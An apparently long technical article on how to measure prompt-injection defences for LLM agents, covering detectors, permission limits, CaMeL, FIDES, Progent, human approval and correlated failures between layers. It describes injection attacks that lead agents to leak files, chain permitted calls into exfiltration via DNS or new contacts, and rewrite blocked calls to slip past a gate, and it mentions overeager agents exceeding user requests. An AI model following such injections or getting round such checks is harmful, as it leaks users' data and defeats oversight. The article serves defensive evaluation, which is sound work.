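Let s be the share of attacks that succeed without the detector, and m the share that the detector misses. With the detector on, the successful attacks are those in both groups. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller group, so the ASR is at most min(s, m). If s + m exceeds 100%, the groups must overlap by at least the excess, so the ASR is at least max(0, s + m − 1).

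If s and m are both 10%, the ASR can be anything from 0% to 10%. Multiplying them gives 1%, which is correct only if the detector is equally likely to miss attacks that would have worked and attacks that would have failed.

With the calendar assistant, a detector that catches 90% of injections could prevent every leak or none. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 invitations contain a crude order to ignore the assistant's instructions, which the model has learned to disregard. The other 100 contain a polite request to forward the spreadsheet, which the model always follows. A detector that recognises only the crude wording flags the 900 and misses the 100, so it has a 90% detection rate but prevents no leaks. Another detector that flags all 100 polite requests and 800 of the crude orders has the same detection rate and prevents every leak.

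These bounds assume that the detector stops every attack it flags and has no effect on the attacks it misses. This assumption fails if a user dismisses the alert, if the system deletes only part of the injection and the rest still works, or if the attacker rewrites the message after being blocked.

The upper bound is useful when the detector misses very few attacks. GPT-4.1 missed 0.13% of injections when Shi and colleagues used it in PromptArmor, so the ASR on those attacks can't exceed 0.13%, however often the agent's model follows injections, as long as deleting the flagged passage disables the attack. But if a hardened model follows only 2% of attacks, a detector that misses 18% of attacks, as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo at a 1% false-positive rate, doesn't guarantee any improvement. The ASR could still be 2%, because the attacks the detector misses could include all those the model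 follows.

A developer can let the detector record its verdicts without blocking anything, then check which of the successful attacks it would have stopped. This gives the detector's miss rate on the attacks that succeed without it. Multiplying that rate by s, the attack success rate (ASR) without the detector, gives the ASR with the detector.

### Half of the emails flagged, but most of the working ones

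*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) collected this kind of data in a public contest. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message to a particular address. In the hardest version, the message had to contain a profit forecast from another email. At two of the four levels, the assistant always read the attacker's email, while at the other two a search function first had to select it from the mailbox.

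The assistant ran on Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini, two models from 2024. The defences were a Microsoft text classifier called Prompt Shield, a probe called TaskTracker, an LLM judge, and spotlighting, which marks outside text so the model can recognise it as data. Participants faced either one defence or all four together, and they knew which defences were in use.

The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew about 371,000 submissions, and the assistant retrieved 362,000 of them. The organisers recorded whether the model called the email tool, both for attacks that a defence had flagged and for attacks that the defences had missed. Each percentage in the table is a share of the row above.

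| Stage reached | Attacks not flagged | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Email retrieved | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Model called the email tool | 7,200 (4.0%) | 34,000 (18.6%) |
| Address was correct | 6,100 (85%) | 28,600 (84%) |
| Content was correct | 3,000 (49%) | 21,400 (75%) |

The defences flagged only about half of the retrieved emails, but they flagged 88% of those that led to a complete and correct call (21,400 of some 24,400). Counting only unflagged attacks reduces the success rate from 6.6% of submissions to 0.8%. If the defences had flagged working and failing attacks equally often, the rate would have fallen only to about 3.3%. Measuring each stage separately on all emails and multiplying the results would therefore have overestimated the success rate by a factor of four.

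Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the goal. This is plausible, because an email that explicitly orders the assistant to use its tool is both more effective and easier to detect than a vague one. But the totals combine 40 versions of the contest, which differ in more than the attacks. Spotlighting doesn't flag emails, so emails in the versions with only spotlighting presumably count as unflagged. Almost none of these emails worked against Phi-3 when the assistant had many emails to read, perhaps because the model handled the altered text poorly. This would lower the success rate of unflagged emails even if there were no trade-off.

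The pattern may also not hold for newer models. Direct orders worked on Phi-3, while attacks on GPT-4o-mini usually had to use misleading text that seemed to belong to its task. As developers train models to ignore direct orders, the attacks that still work are likely to be those that read like normal email, which text classifiers are worst at detecting. A detector could then move from the favourable extreme towards the unfavourable one even if it behaves exactly as before.

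Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested individual detectors on the 25,323 main-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool. The first version of the Microsoft classifier caught 60.4% of them and the LLM judge caught 99.4%. These figures are much more useful to a developer than detection rates on all submissions, because they exclude emails that the model ignored. But they cover only attacks that worked on the two older models. GPT-5.4 later wrote 500 new emails using techniques from the contest, of which 90 triggered an unauthorised call by GPT-5.4-mini and 10 by GPT-5.2.

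### An alarm that looks weak until the failed attacks are removed

The difference between all attacks and successful attacks is even larger for a defence that watches what the agent does. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) adds traps to an agent's tools. It raises an alarm if the agent calls a fake tool whose name only a hijacked agent should find useful, passes on a planted fake password or key, or uses a bank account, email domain or web address in a tool call that isn't on an approved list.

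Rassul and Rashid ran 128 attacks in each of AgentDojo's four settings, or 512 runs per model. AgentShield raised an alarm in 35.6% of runs with GPT-4o-mini, 36.5% with GPT-5-mini, and 25.8% with both Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. These rates are lower than those of most of the better text detectors in Liu's study, but they include runs in which the model ignored the injection and so made no suspicious call for AgentShield to catch. Among the attacks they counted as successful, AgentShield flagged 117 of 129 on GPT-4o-mini (90.7%) and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. Too few attacks succeeded on the other two models to estimate a rate.

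For GPT-4o-mini, s is 25.2% (129 of 512) and m is 64.4%. Only 12 of the 512 runs had a successful attack that went unflagged, so the ASR is 2.3% if the system blocks every call that sets off an alarm. Multiplying s by m would give 16%.

The 100% detection rate on GPT-5-mini needs more caution. In a separate comparison, also with 512 runs per model, Rassul and Rashid report that ASR without defences was 0.0% for GPT-5-mini and 10.0% for GPT-4o-mini. Those figures are hard to reconcile with 125 and 129 successes, so the two analyses seem to count success differently. If the larger counts include runs in which the agent only tried something suspicious, a high detection rate isn't surprising, since AgentShield looks for such attempts.

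The test of attackers who know about the traps is better evidence, because the success rate on GPT-4o-mini was again 10.0%. AgentShield flagged all 43 successful attacks on that model, but missed 5 of 17 on Llama and 2 of 24 on DeepSeek-V3. Llama sometimes put spaces in bank account numbers, which broke the comparison with the list, and DeepSeek-V3 put stolen credentials in a password field that AgentShield didn't check. The researchers wrote these attacks in advance, so a persistent attacker might find more gaps. AgentShield also can't detect an attack that uses approved tools and approved recipients, such as one that sends the salary spreadsheet to an accomplice on the approved list.

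Five repetitions of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, 485 normal runs in total, produced no false alarms. The legitimate recipients in these tasks are known in advance. An office where people write to new customers every day would need a much longer list of legitimate recipients, or would get more false alarms.

### Sorting attacks by where they stopped

A developer can't tell from an ASR of 27% whether to improve the model or the gate. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) therefore sorted attacks by where they stopped. The method, GDA Measurement, records the traffic between the agent program and its model, so a judge can see what the model agreed to do and what the program then blocked.

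Han tested three agent programs (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code) with five models from Chinese developers. The attacks were meant to steal decoy files through a channel that lets one agent give tasks to another. Han ran each of three attacks 20 times on each of the 15 combinations of program and model, for 900 runs in total. An AI agent judged every run twice, and people decided the 94 cases where its verdicts differed or it couldn't reach one.

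The model refused or did only the harmless part of the task in 451 runs. In 124 it began the attack and then stopped on its own. In 82 it went through with the attack but the agent program blocked it, and in 243 the attacker got the data. The program's defences therefore stopped only 9.1% of all attacks, but 25% of the 325 that reached them. The stage-by-stage formula should use the 25% figure. This figure also accounts for retries, because a model whose call was blocked often looked for another way to do the same thing, and Han classified each run by how it ended.

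The agent programs differed in ways that a test of the model alone would have missed. Attackers got the data in 45% of runs with Claude Code and 24% with OpenClaw, even though models refused more attacks in Claude Code (46%) than in OpenClaw (35%). In one of the three attacks, the model kimi-k2.7-code complied every time in OpenClaw, but OpenClaw blocked the attack every time. The same attack on the same model succeeded in all 20 runs in Claude Code and in 35% of runs in Hermes.

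A defence at one stage can also change what happens at the next. Hermes labels messages from other agents as untrusted before the model reads them. For one combination of attack and model, all 20 attacks failed with this label. When Han replaced it with a more neutral one, 60% succeeded. The bounds on the ASR would therefore not apply to a detector that passes on suspicious text with a warning, because the warning changes how often the model complies.

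None of these shares is a typical rate for agents in use. Han chose attacks to produce a variety of outcomes, not the strongest ones available, and none of the agent programs limited what a connected agent could ask for. The shares can also change over time. When Han (2026) repeated the measurement for one attack on OpenClaw in *The Envelope Layer*, the models' refusal rate had fallen from 39% to 16%, and the attack's success rate had risen from 35% to 73%. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Han suggests unannounced model updates and a changed limit on the length of one model's output as possible causes. A developer who multiplies a refusal rate from one month by a blocking rate from another may therefore get an ASR that no version of the system ever had.

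### Attacks that fail because the agent is incompetent

Some attacks get past every defence and still fail, because the agent clicks the wrong button or forgets what it was doing. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens to agents that use websites. It used working copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and of a forum similar to Reddit. The attacker could write posts and comments but couldn't alter the sites themselves. The attacker's goals included deleting the user's project and changing the email address on the user's account.

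Each of the 84 test cases received two scores. An LLM judge decided from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the injection had diverted it from the user's task, and ordinary code checked whether the attacker's goal had been achieved. With OpenAI's o1 model, the injection diverted the agent in 86% of cases, but the agent achieved the attacker's goal in only 17%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 54% and 4%. The agents weren't good at legitimate work on the sites either. The o1 agent completed only 21% of a standard set of tasks when nobody was attacking it.

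Another result from the same tests shows why it is risky to measure only the early stage. When the researchers put o1's general instructions in a different type of message, diverted runs fell from 72 to 49, but completed attacks fell only from 14 to 13. A developer who counted only diverted runs might have reported that successful hijackings fell by about a third. The change seems mostly to have prevented hijackings that would not have led to a completed attack, though the numbers are too small to rule out a real reduction in completed attacks.

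In a measure of how often this particular system was compromised, such failures count as failed attacks, because nothing happened that the user hadn't authorised. But no defence layer caused them, and the protection may disappear when the developer switches to a better model, so it makes sense to report both the ASR and the share of runs in which the agent began to follow the injection.

An incompetent agent can also do damage that AgentDojo's ASR leaves out, as in the Paris hotel task. *Render Before Reading* (2026) gives another example, in which a transfer to the wrong account doesn't count as a success for the attacker even though the user may have lost the money.

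Caution can also lower a model's ASR. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero with its default instructions, but the records showed that it often put off financial actions when details were missing. To test its resistance to injections more directly, the researchers then told it that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification. The original score of zero is relevant to a product that stops to ask, because the hesitation is a real defence there, but it would be misleading for a product that runs unattended with instructions not to ask.

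In the extreme case, an agent can't use its tools at all. Qwen2.5-coder 7B failed to produce a valid tool call in any of ten trivial tasks, and Shaw calls its security unmeasurable rather than good. A developer can check for this by giving the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't do it, its failure to do the task under attack provides no evidence about the defences.

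Few agents built on current models are safe merely because they can't carry out an attack. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 browser tasks, with up to 64 attempts at each. Attacks that had to change something in an application succeeded on 91% of such tasks with Kimi K2, 90% with DeepSeek V3.1, 29% with GPT-5.5 and 8% with Claude Sonnet 5. Attacks that only had to influence the agent's answer succeeded on 81% with GPT-5.5 and 41% with Claude Sonnet 5, so a test that counted a manipulated answer as a compromise would have made both models look far more dangerous. These rates aren't comparable to the WASP results because each task was attempted so many times, but they show that several current models can complete an attacker's task once they follow an injection.

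## How permission limits change what an attack can achieve

In the chain of stages, a permission limit sets the probability that the system allows a particular action to zero, so the ASR for that action is also zero. If the calendar assistant's messaging tool delivers only to colleagues, no wording in an invitation can make the assistant email the salary spreadsheet to a stranger.

A permission limit therefore has no detection rate. If a detector misses 1% of injections, an attacker can look for wording that it misses, but against a limit the attacker has to look for a harmful action that is still allowed. A tester has to look for such actions too, and also needs to know how many of the user's own tasks the limit prevents.

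### From shorter tool lists to tracking data

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Logging the agent in as the user doesn't achieve this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential can let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. The user may be allowed to delete the whole mailbox, but when they ask about Thursday's meetings, they authorise the assistant only to read the calendar.

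The simplest permission limit is a list of allowed tools for each task. In one AgentDojo defence, an LLM picks the tools that the user's request needs before the agent reads any outside data, and the program removes the rest. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested this defence with GPT-4o and counted 20 successful injections, compared with 152 with no defence. Some attacks still succeed because the attacker can use any tool the user's task needs, such as the email-sending tool when the user asks the assistant to answer a customer's email.

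Restricting destinations narrows that gap, since the tool still works but accepts only certain recipients. A sandbox similarly limits programs by running them in isolation, with no access to other files or the network. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

Like an action gate, these limits can't distinguish a user's request from a stranger's when both lead to the same call. Information-flow control tries to solve this by labelling data when a tool returns it. The labels record whether the source is trustworthy and who may read the data, and they stay with the data through later steps. A rule can then block a salary file from being sent outside the company, or block any message whose recipient came from a stranger's text.

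### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers published in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before any outside text arrives. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) notes that its planner works from the user's prompt alone, and *ToolFence* (2026) describes the steps:

1. A privileged LLM translates the user's request into a short program in a language similar to Python. If the user asks for Thursday's agenda to go to the team, the program fetches Thursday's events, extracts the agenda and emails it to the team.
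2. A restricted interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from and what the program may do with it.
3. When a step has to make sense of free text, such as an event description, a quarantined LLM reads the text and returns a structured value.
4. The interpreter checks the recorded origins against a policy when the program calls a tool.

In CaMeL, an injection in the event description reaches only the quarantined LLM. It might corrupt the agenda, but it can't add a step that searches for a salary spreadsheet. The extra model calls and repeated attempts to fix faulty programs make CaMeL much slower than a detector.

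*ATrust* (2026) reports an AgentDojo test of CaMeL with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. Without a defence, the ASR was 10.8% and the agent completed 61.5% of user tasks under attack. With CaMeL, the ASR was zero in three settings and 0.7% in the travel setting, but the agent completed only 37.0% of tasks under attack. In the travel setting, completion without an attack fell from 55% to 5%. The undefended agent's ASR there was also 0.7%, so CaMeL made the agent nearly useless for travel without measurably improving security. *ATrust* presents a competing defence, so its version of CaMeL may not be the best possible.

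CaMeL's policy check matters as much as its separate planner. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the check off, and 138 of 141 injections succeeded in one group of trials with the model MiMo-v2.5. With the check on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but task completion fell sharply. In two of the successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran, which gave the attacker back the control that CaMeL was supposed to remove.

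### FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose one tool call at a time, like an ordinary agent. When a tool returns something less trustworthy than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread, or ask an isolated LLM about it. It can also open the variable, but then the whole conversation counts as untrusted. Before each consequential call, ordinary code checks the labels against the policy.

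Suppose the user asks the assistant to look through three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The isolated LLM answers yes or no, and the planning model receives only that answer. If the answer is yes, the isolated LLM extracts the details into a second variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool. A policy can allow this because the untrusted sender has influenced the planning model by only one bit. The sender still chooses the time and the guests, so an attacker could get an unwanted event into the calendar.

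In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They left out the yes-or-no feature because few tasks needed it. The table shows the share of tasks completed in runs without attacks and the number of injections that succeeded in separate runs with attacks.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
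| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack, even on the ordinary agent. FIDES lets the agent complete more tasks under those checks, except in the travel setting, where GPT-4o handled the variables badly. Using OpenAI's reasoning model o1 raised task completion there from 41% to 68%, so some of the loss in task completion should shrink as models improve.

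The remaining task failures are harder to prevent. About 44% of the banking tasks require the agent to decide what to do based on data it reads, for example by following the instructions in a file. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues intended this, because the labels don't distinguish a bill the user wants to pay from one an attacker planted.

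### Progent narrows the rules as the task unfolds

Progent leaves the agent unchanged and checks its tool calls against a list of rules about tools and their arguments. It blocks any call that no rule allows. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from a particular sender:

1. An LLM writes the first policy from the user's request. It allows only a search for that email.
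2. The to-do list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The LLM proposes rules for the extra tools. A solver, which compares the old and new rules by logic alone, finds that the new policy allows more calls, so the change needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the LLM proposes allowing messages only to that name. This removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
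4. One of the recent emails contains an order to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call. Even if the injection fools the LLM into proposing such a rule, the solver will send the change for approval.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the ASR from 39.9% to 1.0% in a setting that automatically approved every expansion of permissions, to imitate a careless user. With Claude Sonnet 4, the ASR fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. Shi, He and colleagues report task completion only in charts, describing it as maintained with GPT-4o and at most marginally lower with other models.

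This looks like a much better trade-off than CaMeL or FIDES offers, but Progent also guarantees less. It lets the agent read everything and doesn't track where the data in a permitted message came from. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that an injection in a tool result may lead the update step to relax those policies. The three systems' ASRs also aren't directly comparable. For instance, Shi, He and colleagues excluded two attacks that steer the agent to a different hotel, arguing that an attacker who controls the hotel listings wouldn't need an injection.

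### Which of the attacker's goals remain within reach

To evaluate a permission limit, the tester lists what an attacker might want from this particular agent, including goals that use only permitted tools, then marks which goals remain reachable under the policy. *Bounded Agents* (2026) shows a way to do this without waiting for a model to fall for an injection. Its test program inserts the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the attacker controlled the model completely. If the call goes through, the goal is reachable. A failed call is less conclusive, since some inserted calls failed even with no defence because the agent hadn't yet fetched the data those calls needed.

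The tester then runs real injections against the reachable goals and multiplies each goal's ASR by the harm that achieving the goal would cause. The table shows this calculation for the calendar assistant, using invented figures. The ASR is 10% for every reachable goal, so that only the policy differs.

| Attacker's goal | Loss if achieved | Sending open | Known contacts only | Sending removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
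| Email the salary spreadsheet to a stranger | $100,000 | 10% | unreachable | unreachable |
| Email it to a colleague who shouldn't see it | $20,000 | 10% | 10% | unreachable |
| Copy private meetings into an event the attacker can read | $10,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Delete the day's meetings | $2,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An attacker who knows the policy will probably pursue the most harmful goal they can still achieve. The ASR is then 10% under all three policies, but the expected loss per attack falls from $10,000 to $2,000 when the assistant can write only to known contacts, and to $1,000 when it can't send at all. A developer who reported only the ASR would miss this reduction.

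The opposite error is easier to make, and it makes the defence look better. If the test contained only the first goal, limiting the assistant to known contacts would reduce the ASR from 10% to 0%, although attackers could still succeed at the other three as often as before. Published tests come close to this. AgentDojo doesn't label its data, so Costa and colleagues treated a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company can't know which fields future attackers will use. For its comparison with Progent, *Agent-Sentry* similarly chose which items to allow and block by inspecting the agent's environment. It is safer to settle the policy first and have someone else write the attacks.

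Estimates of the losses may be little better than guesses, so a tester could use a severity scale instead. Anthropic rated harmful actions by Claude Code from 0 (a reversible change in the user's own workspace) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company) and reported the share of sessions at 7 or above. Averaging these ratings would be misleading, because a 10 could easily be a thousand times worse than a 5.

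The tester should also count only calls that the system executed. AgentDojo's own checks sometimes score a blocked call as a successful attack, a fault that Costa and colleagues and Shi, He and colleagues both had to correct by hand. In *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates on tool calls, AgentDojo reported an ASR of 10.5% for a gated Llama agent in the Slack setting, although none of the malicious calls ran.

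### Harm through permitted actions

Counting only executed calls can also miss harm that the benchmark doesn't check for. In the banking tests of *NOMOS*, no attack that AgentDojo counted as successful got through the gate, but injections still diverted payments to payees the user already knew. AgentDojo didn't count these because the money hadn't gone to the attacker. In nine workspace pairs, the Llama agent carried out deletions that the attacker had ordered. In a travel task, it emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request, which the written policy didn't forbid.

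An attacker can also influence a permitted decision without giving the agent instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation. An agent that chooses a hotel has to read reviews, and false ones can change its choice. Data labels don't help much, since the user wanted the agent to rely on the reviews.

Policies are often too broad because people find narrow ones annoying. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Almost all of these rules were very broad. 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed a whole programming language, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. A developer who tests a product with its default limits may therefore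 be testing a configuration that many users no longer use.

Even a sensible rule can have a faulty implementation. *AGATE*, by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), describes a gate that checks whether someone authorised an action and where its data came from. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gate's recipient check accepts a message if any one recipient is approved. If the calendar assistant used such a check, an attacker could have the spreadsheet sent to both a known contact and a stranger. The "unreachable" entry in the first row of the table would then be wrong.

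Steps that are harmless on their own can also combine to cause harm. In one of the *AGATE* scenarios, maintenance instructions tell the agent to read a "deployment check" value from a file and put it in a DNS record, part of the public directory that translates domain names into network addresses. Agents often have good reasons to do both, but here the value is a secret credential and the attacker can read the record. A sandbox that blocks web uploads but leaves DNS open would allow the same kind of leak. Testers therefore have to look for sequences of calls that achieve the attacker's goal. For instance, if the calendar assistant can add contacts, an attacker could have it add a stranger and then send the file to that stranger, who now counts as a "known contact".

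AGATE tries to catch such sequences by storing text from untrusted or protected sources and looking for it in later calls that cross a boundary. In a simulated mailbox task, it blocked a permanent deletion based on a forged approval. The agent then rewrote the call's parameters, the text no longer matched, and the second call went through. The same check also refused at least one call in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of those tasks failed as a result.

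Attackers may also switch to another route when a limit blocks one. In an OpenClaw deployment, the number of attack sequences that succeeded through reading rose from three to eight after the operators restricted the agent's ability to execute commands. This only suggests a switch, because the counts don't cover a matched set of attacks before and after the change. Still, it is a reason to retest every attack goal after tightening any limit.

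### The Rule of Two

Some developers prefer to limit the combination of abilities an agent has, which is simpler than writing a policy for every tool. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the best-known proposal. As Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) summarises it, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities in a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections:

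- processing untrustworthy inputs
- accessing sensitive systems or private data
- changing state or communicating externally

This is sound advice for preventing data theft. The spreadsheet can't leak if the assistant never reads strangers' invitations, can't open the file, or has no way to send or write anything. But Conffab's diagram goes too far in marking every pair of abilities as "safe". An agent with no private data could still publish an attacker's text in the user's name, and one that can't act could still give the user a false summary of a bill, which the user then pays. Meta itself aims only to avoid the most serious consequences of an injection.

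The main objection is that useful agents, like the calendar assistant, need all three. So does Meta's own example, Email-Bot, which reads mail from anyone, searches the inbox and sends replies. The limit applies per session, so a developer could have the agent read strangers' mail in one session and send messages in another. However, an injection can carry over to the later session if the agent saves notes, as in the OpenClaw attacks that planted content for the agent to act on later.

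The tests of FIDES give a rough idea of how much the rule limits an agent's usefulness. An ordinary agent with policy checks loses most of its consequential tools once it has read something untrusted, which is close to enforcing the rule in the middle of a run. That halved task completion in the workspace tests and cut it from 93% to 20% in the Slack tests. FIDES recovered part of the loss by tracking individual pieces of data. The objection is therefore right about a strict version of the rule, but the rule is still a good default because it makes a developer justify each exception. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three abilities should work under supervision, such as human approval. The agents people most want need all three, so their protection depends on how well a person judges which actions to approve.

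### What people refuse when an agent asks

Progent's attack success rate fell to 0% in tests where a person reviewed every expansion of permissions, but Shi, He and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any malicious address. They also found that only 6% of policy updates needed approval, which would help a real reviewer stay attentive.

Ordinary users approve nearly everything, as the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts suggests (an earlier Anthropic article put it at 93%). But evaluations should measure the share of dangerous requests that people refuse.

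Anthropic measured how often people refuse dangerous permission prompts, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was about. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. If a gate escalated every attack to reviewers like these, about 86% of the attacks would get through, so a test that counts each escalation as a block greatly overstates the protection.

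The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers might be more careful with their own data. People can also be more critical of some kinds of question than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared to 3% of permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably come from users who wanted a different plan, but it still makes sense to ask rarely and about something the user can judge, such as whether to send the salary spreadsheet to a particular outside address, instead of asking them to approve each tool call.

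Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project go ahead without it. For everything else, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not outside text or the agent's explanations, so an injection can't reach it directly. A quick first check flags suspicious actions, and a second check reasons about those before blocking any.

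The two checks together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real dangerous actions. With so few real cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The real cases came from an overeager agent exceeding the user's request, not from injections. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

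The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so also requiring their approval would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. In real use, too, manual approval did not outperform auto mode: among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared to 2.4% with auto mode. However, users choose their own mode, and those who prefer manual approval may do riskier work.

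These figures all come from the company that sells the product. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from an outside test. Auto mode missed 81% of risky actions in 128 scenarios that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised, and many of those actions were file edits that never reached the classifier. The 89% was for clearly dangerous commands, so the two results don't conflict. An injected request to send a file to a plausible business partner is probably closer to the ambiguous cases, and neither test measured how often people would refuse it.

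## Whether the layers miss the same attacks

Anthropic's paid testers were the only remaining defence against dangerous commands that the auto mode classifier had allowed. They refused a smaller share of these commands than of dangerous commands in general.

Developers often justify a stack of defences by multiplying miss rates. If a detector misses 10% of attacks and an action gate also misses 10%, only 1% should get past both. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) makes this argument for a proposed seven-layer defence of government chatbots. It estimates that attacks which escalate gradually over a conversation get past a filter for the meaning of messages 30% of the time, a conversation-state tracker 15%, an anomaly detector 20%, and human review 5%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.045%, so about one attack in 2,200 would get past all four.

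The multiplication is valid only if the layers' misses are independent, meaning that an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The chain of stages didn't need this assumption, because it used each layer's miss rate on the attacks that had got past the earlier stages. Published scores are miss rates on all attacks, so anyone who multiplies them assumes independence.

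### The joint miss rate of two layers

Suppose two layers judge the same attacks and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of them. The joint miss rate, the share that both miss, is

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. To calculate it, a tester records 1 for each attack a layer misses and 0 for each one it catches, then takes the ordinary correlation coefficient of the two columns. The equation is exact because it only rearranges the definition of that coefficient. The joint miss rate equals the product of the two layers' miss rates when ρ is zero, and is higher when ρ is positive and lower when it is negative. The tester needs results from both layers on every attack, including attacks the earlier layer would normally have stopped.

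Even a small correlation raises the joint miss rate by a large factor when each layer misses few attacks. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks miss 1% together if ρ is zero and 1.9% if it is 0.1. If each layer misses only 1%, the same correlation raises the joint miss rate from 0.01% to 0.11%, about eleven times as much. The joint rate still can't exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, as with the bounds for a detector and an agent.

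### Attacks that are hard for every layer

Layers can miss the same attacks even if separate teams built them and they share no parts. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why for ordinary software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write it separately and letting the versions vote on each result. Eckhardt and Lee defined θ as the share of all programmers whose version would fail on a particular input. Two randomly chosen versions both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. Unless every input is equally difficult, the variance is positive and the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

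The same calculation works for attacks. Suppose half of the attacks are easy to catch and half are hard, and each of two layers misses 1% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones. Each layer misses 10% overall. Together they miss 0.01% of the easy attacks and 3.61% of the hard ones, which averages 1.81%, instead of the 1% expected if their misses were independent overall. The correlation between the two layers' misses is only 0.09.

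The result also depends on the mix of attacks. If only a tenth of them were hard, each layer would miss 2.8%, and the joint miss rate would be 0.37%, nearly five times the product of the two layers' miss rates. If all of them were hard, each layer would miss 19%, and the joint miss rate would equal the product, 3.61%. The correlation would then be zero, but the stack would let through far more attacks. A correlation applies only to the set of attacks it was measured on, and a low one doesn't mean that the stack is secure.

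Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions built by different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so the versions can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose the second layer in the example instead misses 19% of the attacks that are easy for the first layer and 1% of those that are hard for it. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but together they miss only 0.19%.

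Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied these ideas to software that detects intruders in a network. They pointed out that a second detector that is strong against the attacks most likely to get past the first may be a better choice than one with a higher individual score. For the calendar assistant, this might mean combining a detector that recognises crude orders with a gate that checks recipients and ignores wording.

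To find such a pair, a developer needs miss rates for each type of attack. Littlewood and Strigini show that if one layer misses every attack of a given type with about the same probability, the developer can safely multiply the two layers' rates within that type and then average over the types. Even without that condition, the joint miss rate for each type can't exceed the smaller of the two layers' rates. In the example with opposite strengths, this caps the joint miss rate at 1%, whereas the overall scores cap it only at 10%. Attackers control the mix of attacks, so a developer should also check the type with the highest joint miss rate.

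### False alarms add up

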